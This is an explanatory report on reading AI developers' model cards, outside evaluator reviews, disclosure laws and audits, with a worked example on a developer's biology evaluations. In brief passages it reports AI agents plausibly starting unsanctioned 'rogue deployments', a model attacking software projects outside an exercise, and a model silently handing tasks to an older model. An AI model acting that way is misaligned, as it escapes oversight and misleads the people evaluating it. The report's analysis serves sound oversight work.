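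Other findings from the institute, such as GPT-6 Astra's attacks on software projects outside an exercise, reach readers through developers' model cards, where the developer decides how prominent they are. In a separate report, the evaluator could at least choose which findings to put first.

### Two accounts of the same evidence

Readers learn most when they can compare an evaluator's report with the developer's account, and the evaluator's report isn't always the better one. When a LessWrong reader asked which version of GPT-5 METR had tested, Sato answered "gpt-5-thinking" and said that OpenAI's system card was clearer on this point than METR's report. Someone who read only METR's report could have applied its results to the wrong version.

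Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR, which had also seen a private version of the report and other data, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own numbers, just below the threshold.

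Anthropic's sentence was true by that calculation, but the figure of 1.97 was only 1.5% below the threshold, and estimates of this kind are much less precise than that. METR's estimate of the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A reader who saw only "less than a factor of 2" might have guessed 1.5 and wrongly concluded that the figure was well below the threshold.

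According to KSL, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Rodriguez reports that Anthropic later stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had crossed the threshold, citing both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. METR's finding may not have influenced that decision, but it gave the public a much better idea of how close Anthropic had been to the threshold in August.

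Anthropic had also put estimates in its cards. According to thezvi, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. This is a lower bound, so the true figure could be much higher. Combined with the upper bound of "less than 2", it would put the speed-up between 1.5 and 2 if both figures described the same period and used the same measure, which they may not have.

### Objections that disappear in the draft

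A final report may also leave out disagreements that the developer and evaluator settled before publication. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and saw both a redacted and an unredacted draft. METR asked for more evidence, which led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review. The revisions probably improved both documents, but someone who reads only the final versions may see that the two organisations agree without knowing how much they disagreed at first.

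METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research. The original contains METR's objections, and the update takes account of the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explains the differences. Readers can therefore see what METR first objected to, including a miscounted survey response. The update alone would have made Anthropic's first draft look better than it was.

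### Do working relationships change the findings?

METR admits that its relationships with companies influenced the Frontier Risk Report. These relationships were one reason for the silent exit and for METR's "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR writes that it stands by its claims and conclusions "even in light of these considerations".

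A commenter on the post concluded that METR "refrained from unflattering claims to preserve working relationships". This is harsher than what METR wrote, because it leaves out the condition that the claims were weak and not very relevant. A careful evaluator with no relationships to protect would cut many such claims too. But if METR cut weak flattering claims less readily, the report would be somewhat too favorable, even if every sentence in it were true.

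METR's statement that it stands by its conclusions covers only what it published, so it doesn't fully address the worry, which is mostly about what METR left out. The statement still carries some weight because METR's central conclusion was uncomfortable for the companies. It concluded that AI agents inside them could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission.

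The best evidence that METR will publish bad news is its later work on Anthropic. Shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, METR stated publicly that the company's risk report understated the acceleration. But this was a large finding about a central question, and METR had secured the right to publish its overall conclusions. Pressure from its relationship with a company is more likely to affect smaller things, such as a detail that METR doesn't insist on keeping.

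Evaluators can have personal as well as institutional ties to AI companies. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of the report on Anthropic was offered a job by the company during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to step aside. It also said that none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time, though it had acknowledged in May that some staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

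METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. It accepts no payment for these evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models, and in the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million. But only a company can give METR access to its unreleased models or internal data, and a company that disliked one report could decline to take part in the next.

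## What does the law require to be published, and who sees the rest?

Outside evaluators depend on voluntary agreements, but some laws now set minimum disclosure requirements for the largest developers. As of December 2026, California's law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models are in force. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

Suppose a developer asks its model 100 questions about biological weapons and sets a threshold of 50 correct answers. The model answers 48 correctly. In the model card, the developer reports that the model scored "below our threshold" but gives neither the score nor the threshold. The statement is true, but the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the test can't show that the model's real ability is below the threshold.

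### California asks for summaries

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires more of "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Most of the contents are basic: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of four more things:

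- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- what else it did to follow its safety framework

A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

The law limits "catastrophic risk" to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This part of the law doesn't cover how a model talks to a distressed teenager, which a school might want to know.

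The deadline matters more than the list of what must be published. It applies whenever outsiders can use a model, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so Google's delay in publishing the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be hard to defend now, even for a preview. But only summaries are due when outsiders get access, so Meta's later publication of its full report on Muse Spark wouldn't break the law if the launch material already contained the summaries.

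SB 53 doesn't define "summary" or mention scores, baselines, numbers of questions or elicitation. It encourages developers to follow the industry's best practices but doesn't require them to. In the test case, "below our threshold" therefore probably complies. A critic could argue that 48 is the result and "below our threshold" is only a conclusion drawn from it. The law lists assessments and their results separately, which slightly supports the critic, but the result of a risk assessment could just as well be its conclusion.

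SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, so if the framework promises to publish scores, leaving one out breaks the law. The developer may weaken the promise later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The requirement to follow the framework makes existing promises more valuable to readers, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

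### Is an omission a redaction?

SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It does not let them redact information just to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

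If the developer in the test case first wrote "48 correct answers, below our threshold of 50" and then blacked out the numbers, it would need one of the permitted reasons, and none of them fits a bare score well. The developer would also have to tell readers about the redaction.

A developer that never put the numbers in its report can argue that it redacted nothing. The law refers to redacting information "in a document" and doesn't specify whether leaving something out of a summary counts. On this reading, a developer can avoid both the required explanation and the duty to keep the numbers for five years by leaving them out of the report from the start.

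One argument against this reading is that courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and the redaction rule achieves little if developers can avoid it so easily. But every summary leaves things out, and if each omission were a redaction, a developer would have to explain thousands of them. The legislature is very unlikely to have meant that when it asked for summaries. A court might adopt a middle position, for example that a developer must explain the absence of a figure on which its conclusion depends, but the text contains no such rule.

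### When a true sentence misleads

SB 53 also bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks either. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

This is the most likely way for "below our threshold" to break the law. The developer could say that it applied its rule, found that 48 is less than 50, and reported the outcome. That is a decent defence if its staff believed the result was reassuring. It is much weaker if they had written to each other that the test was too close to call, and weaker still if the model first scored 55 and the developer retested it with worse prompts until the score fell.

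SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company it applies to. The law also prohibits smaller frontier developers from misleading the public, but the penalty applies only to large developers.

The Attorney General would also have to find out about the 48. SB 53 gives the state no routine access to test records, so the information may well have to come from an employee. The law protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list journalists. Employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, although the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information about them each year from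 2027.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, so a model kept inside the company doesn't need one, however capable it is.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days of their discovery, and from 2027 it must publish anonymised information about them. SB 53 does not require the office to publish similar information about the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn even how many there were. The public can read only the developer's framework, which must describe its general approach to risks from internal use.

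If the model in the test case were for internal use only, the developer wouldn't have to publish even "below our threshold". It could probably send the same sentence to the state, because the law again requires a summary without specifying its contents.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report on the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of the models that do important work inside the company. The reports would include, for example, the models' scores on tests related to automating AI research, how long the models usually work without human steering, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Developers would update the scores after each major internal change or every 90 days, whichever came first.

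Some of this would reveal a company's plans. If a developer disclosed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only general descriptions and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They admit that this arrangement doesn't help a company whose practices would worry the regulator, but answer that the company gains by finding the problem early. That is probably true of most problems, but it won't persuade a company that already knows about one and doesn't want to fix it.

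### Two documents in the EU

The EU separates what the regulator reads from what the public reads. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and they can show this by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show some other way that it complies with the Act.

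Under the Code, a developer gives a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report covers the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and the developer's reasons for believing that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can see what a typical question looks like. Charnock and colleagues note that the report must also describe how the developer uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies which details about internal use to disclose.

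The public gets a shortened version with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but only to the extent that publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

In the test case, "below our threshold" would almost certainly be enough for the public version, since it is a high-level description of a result. It would probably not be enough for the model report, because the AI Office couldn't judge the developer's reasons without the result they are based on. The Code leaves open when a public summary is "necessary". A developer could argue that outsiders don't need one because the AI Office has the full report. Outside researchers could answer that they often find mistakes a regulator misses.

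### New York and Illinois

The law firm Davis Polk reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Assembly's version of the amendments, on the New York State Senate's website, repeats California's rules on summaries, redactions and misleading statements almost word for word. Hochul signed the Senate's version. If its wording is the same on these points, the test case will have the same answer in New York from January as it has in California now.

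New York may still end up giving readers more information. The Assembly text requires a large developer to describe its framework "in detail", including how it defines its thresholds, whereas California's law doesn't use those words. A reader who can look up the threshold of 50 at least knows that a result reported only as "below" the threshold was under 50. From 2028, New York's new AI office must also publish an annual report, which can include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

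The office will also have some technical help. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' frameworks. Penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

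Illinois's SB 315 requires similar summaries in machine-readable form, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That makes it easier to compare many cards, but a result reported only as "below our threshold" is no more informative in that format.

The bigger difference is that Illinois requires audits. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must understand frontier AI safety and have no financial conflicts. According to Wilson Sonsini, the company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published material. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the company must then publish a high-level summary and a redacted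 audit report and send both to the state.

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) says it covers compliance with the section on safety frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it covers the developer's obligations under the whole act, as well as its internal controls. In the test case, an auditor with the wider scope would have to assess whether "below our threshold" is an adequate and honest summary. An auditor with the narrower scope might only check whether the developer ran the test and applied the threshold as it had promised in its framework. Either way, the audit may come months after the developer publishes the summary at release.

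California doesn't yet require such audits. An earlier bill, SB 1047, had a section on them, but the legislature left it out of SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In September 2026 the state created standards for AI audits and a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The standards and register make an audit more credible if a company has one.

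All the state rules could change if Congress acts. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would originally have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she also wants disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That would cover some of the internal use that companies now report only in confidence. Her Republican co-sponsor hadn't agreed to the changes.

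### Testing for the White House

The US government also tests models before release, under an arrangement that it doesn't plan to describe in public. Semafor reports that the White House talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for assessing cybersecurity risks. Developers are asked to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. People familiar with the matter told Politico that the framework would cover only the top models from US developers.

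AI safety advocates criticised the secrecy. Semafor's columnist concedes that nobody would accept secret drug approvals or secret car safety tests, but thinks there is little to hide yet because the science is so new. He also argues that the government mainly wants to learn what new models can do before others do, which could help it with cyberattack and cyberdefence.

That is a good reason to keep the methods and any newly discovered weaknesses secret, but a less convincing one for hiding whether a particular model was tested or whether the testers asked for changes. The US and UK institutes published success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, apparently without helping attackers much.

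The arrangement wouldn't affect the biology test in the invented case. If the test were about hacking, federal testers might get a very different score from the developer's, and nobody outside would know. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a confidentiality clause in such a contract might let a developer leave the government's findings out of its summary.

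### What an auditor could add

Private auditors could be a middle way between publishing everything and trusting the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that transparency can't be enough on its own, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. They want auditors to check companies' safety claims using non-public information, as financial auditors do with company accounts.

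Since some audits are much more thorough than others, they propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| 2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
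| 3 | Take fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine its systems, processes and risks more fully | Not yet |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

At Level 1, an auditor could probably confirm from the developer's records that the model scored 48 and that the threshold was 50. At Level 2, the auditor might interview staff and discover that the threshold had been 45 until the week before the test. The auditor would need Level 4 to be confident that the developer hadn't swapped in a weaker model or faked the records.

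Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own tests and criteria, so an auditor could object that 50 is a poor threshold. An audit that only checks whether a company followed its own framework, as Illinois's may do, would not assess the threshold itself. They think audit conclusions should expire when the facts behind them change, which could happen within days of a software update.

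Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing. But the paper also warns that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. It calls for a separate body to supervise auditors and protection against companies shopping around for a lenient one, and it wants auditors to depend less on payment from the companies they audit.

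### Who could find out about the 48?

| Who | What they see | What they can establish | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reader | The card and the safety framework | That the developer claims to be below its threshold, and possibly what the threshold is | The same |
| California officials | The same, plus incident reports and confidential summaries about internal use | Little more, unless an employee talks or the Attorney General investigates | Anonymised annual reports on incidents and employees' complaints |
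| EU AI Office | The model report | The reported score and the reasons for release | A high-level summary, where necessary |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Unredacted material | At least whether the developer followed its framework | A summary and a redacted audit report |
| White House testers | The model, before release | How it does on their own cyber tests | No details planned |

A regulator sometimes has less information than a reader of published results would. A California official who receives only a summary can't work out the margin of error, but anyone could if the developer published the 48 and the 50. The AI Office should get the figure, but it still relies on the developer's account of how it ran the test. An auditor with access to the records can check that account.

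The public mostly gets another verdict in words. An auditor's statement that the developer complied with its framework is more reliable than the developer's own "below our threshold", because the auditor has less to gain from a good result, but readers still can't check the calculation themselves. A regulator may not publish a verdict at all. If the AI Office receives a model report and takes no public action, outsiders can't tell whether it was satisfied, is still asking questions, or hasn't read the report.

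## How can an outside reader work with an incomplete card?

A reader can learn a good deal from an incomplete card by separating the developer's conclusions from its evidence and checking how far the evidence goes. This takes seven steps:

1. List each conclusion about risk.
2. Find the test or argument that the developer offers for it.
3. Note the score, the number of questions or attempts, the baseline, the threshold, the elicitation and the active safeguards. (STREAM's criteria make a longer checklist.)
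4. Mark what is missing.
5. Compare the previous card for dropped tests and changed methods.
6. Look for the outside evaluator's own report.
7. Write down the strongest conclusion that the public evidence allows.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, is a good one to practise on. The example below starts with the executive summary's statements on chemical and biological weapons, since many people will read only the summary. The details of the tests come from the card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published two months earlier.

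### The conclusions

In the summary, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities (help with known weapons) but not CB-2 capabilities (replacing the rare experts needed for novel ones). It justifies the second conclusion by saying that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had counted against CB-2 in that model.

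The passage contains no scores, but it compares Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, which scored far above the experts on SecureBio's virology test. If "modestly" means a few points, Opus 5.5 also scored far above them. This is a guess about what Anthropic means, so a reader who writes it down should label it as a guess.

The CB-2 conclusion deserves most of the reader's time. Anthropic already applies safeguards for CB-1, so a mistake there would mostly inconvenience biologists. A mistaken "no" on CB-2 could leave a serious danger without the safeguards meant for it.

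An outside reader is unlikely to find a single decisive score. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's framework has put less emphasis since February 2026 on thresholds that rule a capability in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk.

### The tests

Anthropic ran five kinds of automated biology test on Opus 5. The first three rows of the table cover known weapons, and the last two novel ones.

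| Test | Result | Level Anthropic calls notable | Not stated in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on acquiring a virus | 0.802 and 0.872 | Above 0.80 | Number of attempts, margin of error |
| Virology questions with images | 0.59 | 0.221, the expert average | Number of questions |
| DNA fragments that get past screening | 7 of 10 pathogens, on at least one screening method | All 10 on at least one method ("low concern"), or one pathogen on every method ("high concern") | Whether any pathogen got past every method |
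| Designing RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of 57 specialists | The 75th percentile, then the best specialist | The scores, which are in charts |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Better than that model | The scores, which are in charts |

The gap in the third row is easy to miss. Anthropic writes that Opus 5 did not reach the "low concern" level. This does not rule out "high concern", although the names of the levels suggest it does, because a model could fail with three pathogens and still get a fourth past every screening method.

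Anthropic tested several snapshots (versions saved during training) and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate what the model can do at its best, but it makes small differences between models less meaningful, because the highest of several scores is partly due to luck.

In July, Anthropic reported virology scores of 0.59 for Opus 5 and 0.56 for Mythos 5. Its later card for Mythos 5.1 lists 0.59 for Mythos 5 as well. If Anthropic used the same 322 questions as OpenAI, each score has a margin of error of about 0.05, so chance could explain the original gap of 0.03. Chance could not easily explain the gap of 0.12 between Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.47.

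The two tests on novel weapons have real strengths. The data were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied the data, graded the RNA task with the same rubric it had used for people. The human participants had two to three hours, and the model had two hours of tool use in each of eight attempts.

However, neither test supports the conclusion that Opus 5 lacks CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic describes the skills they measure as "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel biological sequences or predicting how they behave. A poor score would therefore have supported that conclusion, but Opus 5 passed the first notable level on both tests, so the conclusion has to rest on other evidence.

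### Three runs of a protein project

It comes mainly from Anthropic's view that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at long, open-ended research. Anthropic writes that Opus 5 gets lost in checking its own work and spends too much effort on details. It ran out of time after hours of debugging a checking procedure in several cases, though Anthropic doesn't say how many.

The most concrete evidence is a small experiment. A model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins that bind to GDF-8, a muscle-regulating protein, but not to its close relative GDF-11. Mythos 5 tried once and delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried twice. One run produced 17 unranked designs after giving up on distinguishing the two proteins. The other produced no designs and gave no output for its last eight hours.

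If success means delivering what the task asked for, Mythos 5 succeeded in its only run and Opus 5 failed in both of its runs. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run such experiments at scale. A reader needs some statistics to judge how much the small number of runs matters.

### What a few trials can show

The usual formula for a margin of error works badly for very small samples. An alternative is an "exact" 95% interval, which covers the underlying success rates that could plausibly have produced the result. For 3 successes in 10 trials, the lower limit is about 7%, because at that rate a model would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of such tests. The upper limit is about 65%, because at that rate a model would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5% of them.

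| Result | Success rate observed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 2 | 0% | 0% to 84% |
| 1 in 3 | 33% | 1% to 91% |
| 3 in 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 in 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 60 in 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |

The uncertainty intervals for scores of 3 out of 10 and 6 out of 10 overlap a great deal, so a model that doubles its score on a ten-question test may not have improved.

There is a shortcut for a test with no successes. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is 30 or more, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no success in 30 attempts, the true rate could still be about 10%. With none in 3,000, it could be about 0.1%. (This limit puts the whole 5% on one side. The intervals in the table put 2.5%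 on each side, which gives about 3.7/*n*.)

The shortcut works only if the reader knows *n*. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of its cyber safeguards, but doesn't give the number of attempts. Attackers also learn from their failures, so a limit that assumes separate, identical attempts may not hold for them.

These intervals don't account for mistakes in the test itself, such as weak elicitation, and they apply only to the kind of task tested. Eight attempts at one RNA problem are evidence of how reliably the model solves that problem, but much weaker evidence of how it would do on others.

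In the protein experiment, the other model's two failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 84%, and Mythos 5's success in its only run is compatible with a rate as low as 2.5%. If the two models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was Mythos 5's.

The runs still contain more information than a count of successes. Opus 5 got stuck in the same way both times, which fits what Anthropic saw in other work. But the experiment used an early snapshot, and better elicitation, such as stepping in when the model went silent or telling it to limit its checks, might produce much better results.

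### The previous cards

In 2025, Anthropic reported ten kinds of biological evaluation for Claude Opus 4. Only three of them appear in the Opus 5 chapter: the long virology tasks, the virology questions with images and the DNA test.

Three of the seven missing evaluations depended on people: two rounds of expert red-teaming and the trial in which groups wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic recruited participants for that trial through two contractors, and Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic ran nothing similar for Opus 5 because it judged that the model did not advance the frontier.

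The other four were LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological weapons, a test of creative biology and a set of short computational tasks. None of them appears in the Opus 5 chapter. Anthropic may have explained their removal in one of the cards in between, so a reader who wants the reason has to check those cards one by one.

Anthropic handled a change to the RNA test well. It explained that it added two new measures because they were better at separating recent models, and it kept its notable levels tied to the old measures so that the results remained comparable.

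Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 but gave them different safeguards. Opus 5 got the same level of protection as Opus 4.8, while Opus 5.5 got the expanded biological safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, had asked why Fable needed stricter biology filters if Opus 5, which looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology, did not. The change suggests that Anthropic was more worried about Opus 5.5 than its unchanged conclusions indicate, though it may also have wanted the same rules for all its strongest models.

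The threshold may also have changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A reader would need to know when and how the definition changed before treating "not CB-2" in July and "not CB-2" in September as the same finding.

### The outside evaluators

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside organisations that tested the model before release. A reader could easily assume they checked the biology results.

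METR's summary adds nothing to the evidence on biological weapons, because METR (2026) studied how much the model might speed up AI research. It had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It also states that it did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A reader would need to find out what Frontier Design tested before counting it as support.

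MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* gives an outside opinion on the model that Anthropic used for comparison. It urges Anthropic to work with third parties on new CB-2 tests, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated CB-2 test was the RNA task, which Anthropic had introduced in May. These requests also address the weakest part of the case for Opus 5, because its automated tests could not settle the question and Anthropic ran no tests with human participants.

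### The strongest conclusion

The evidence on known weapons is firm enough to make treating Opus 5 as CB-1 reasonable, since the model scored far above the expert average on virology questions and reached the notable level on both long tasks. On novel weapons, a careful reader could write: "Anthropic judged that Opus 5 can't replace the rare experts. Its automated tests don't show this, and its most concrete evidence is two failed runs of an early version."

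For Opus 5.5, the summary supports a weaker statement: "Anthropic considers the model about as capable as Mythos 5.1 in biology, has applied stricter safeguards than it did to Opus 5, and believes that known weaknesses keep it below CB-2." Anthropic's judgement may still be sound, since its staff have used these models far more than any outsider has. But a regulator deciding whether to ask for more evidence needs to know which parts of the case are measurement and which are judgement.

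### What rerunning a test can settle

Some benchmarks are public, so a reader with a little money can rerun them. A rerun can show whether an ordinary score is reproducible, how much it depends on the settings, and how rival models compare under the same conditions. Rerunning works best for subjects such as mathematics, where safeguards rarely interfere.

When outsiders rerun a developer's test, a higher score is more informative than a lower one. If they get 70% where the developer reported 50%, and the questions haven't leaked, the developer's figure understated what the model can do. If they get 30%, the developer may have used better tools or a version without safeguards.

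Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a public hacking test, show how many settings can differ between a developer's test and an outsider's. Opus 5 captured an average of 9.62 of 16 possible flags per attempt without prompts to keep going, and 10.14 when the software prompted it to continue. Anthropic had raised the time limit from 5 hours to 12 and turned off the safeguards that customers face. An outsider can copy the time limit and the prompts but can't turn off the safeguards.

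*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers scored Claude Fable 5, which passed some questions to the older Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers, so its score blends the two models. Vals AI published one set of scores with those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It reported that Fable 5 refused almost all questions on biology and cybersecurity. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log rather than in the response, so a tester who didn't check the log could have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work.

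If a share *r* of a test's questions goes to an older model that scores *f*, and the new model scores *s* on the rest, the blended score is (1 − *r*)*s* + *rf*. With *r* at 35%, *s* at 60% and *f* at 40%, the result is 53%. If nearly every question in a virology test went to Opus 4.8, a rerun on Fable 5 would score about 0.47 at best. That would be no reason to doubt the higher score Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.

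Opus 5.5 has similar limits. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8, and its biology safeguards can interfere with legitimate research. Anthropic also stops users with newer API accounts from editing the model's earlier context, so they may be unable to repeat tests that rely on such edits. Verified security professionals and biology organisations can apply for broader access, which could bring a rerun closer to Anthropic's own conditions but may not include the helpful-only version.

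### What a reader can safely ask for

If a rerun can't help, a reader can ask the developer for more information. A good request names one missing item and doesn't require the developer to publish anything dangerous.

The simplest request is for the score without the questions. For Opus 5, a reader could ask how many long research projects Anthropic tried and how many the model finished. With those two numbers, the reader could replace "several instances" with a rate and an uncertainty interval.

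Publishing one redacted example would also take little work. The GDF-8 project is a useful substitute because it has nothing to do with weapons but still lets readers see what the model had to do and how it failed. A similar example for the long virology tasks would show whether they require planning or mostly recall.

A threshold stated in advance would help most with CB-2. Before testing its next model, Anthropic could announce that it will run 20 protein projects and say how many successes would make it reconsider its conclusion. If all 20 failed, the upper limit on the success rate would fall from 84% to 17%. The projects would cost $200,000 if every run used its full budget.

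### How a hash can fix a result in place

A developer that can't publish its full results can still commit to them by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of results. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or to make a second file with the same code.

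The developer puts all its results in one file, calculates the file's hash and prints it in the card. Months later it gives the file to an auditor, a court or the public. The recipient calculates the hash again, and if it matches the one in the card, the developer hasn't changed the file since it published the hash.

The file also needs a long random string. Suppose the file contained only the sentence "The model answered 48 of 100 questions correctly." An outsider who guessed the wording could hash all 101 possible versions, from 0 to 100, and see which one matched. The random string makes such guessing infeasible. The developer reveals the string together with the file.

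Because a developer can edit its own card, the date needs independent proof, which an outside archive can provide. ConductAtlas (2026), for example, stores dated SHA-256 hashes of Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5. Its hashes from 8 July and 14 July differ, so the document changed between those dates. The hashes don't show what changed, so ConductAtlas compared the texts. It found 251 altered sentences, many with only formatting changes, and no apparent change to the safety findings. This card is public, but the method would work equally well for withheld results.

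A hash doesn't prove that the results are true, that the test was any good or that the file is complete. A developer could hash false figures or leave out its worst test. It could also prepare two files, one flattering and one not, publish both hashes without explanation and later reveal only the file it prefers. The hash is also useless unless someone eventually sees the file.

Most of these problems have partial remedies. Before testing, the developer can publish a hash of a test plan that lists every test and threshold. Afterwards, it can publish a hash of the results. It can also say who will open the files and when. That person could then find any missing tests by comparing the plan with the results. The comparison would not reveal false figures, so someone also has to check the records.

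### A named outsider's word

An attestation is a signed statement by an outsider who has seen the evidence. It can cover things a hash can't, such as whether the score in the card matches the test logs.

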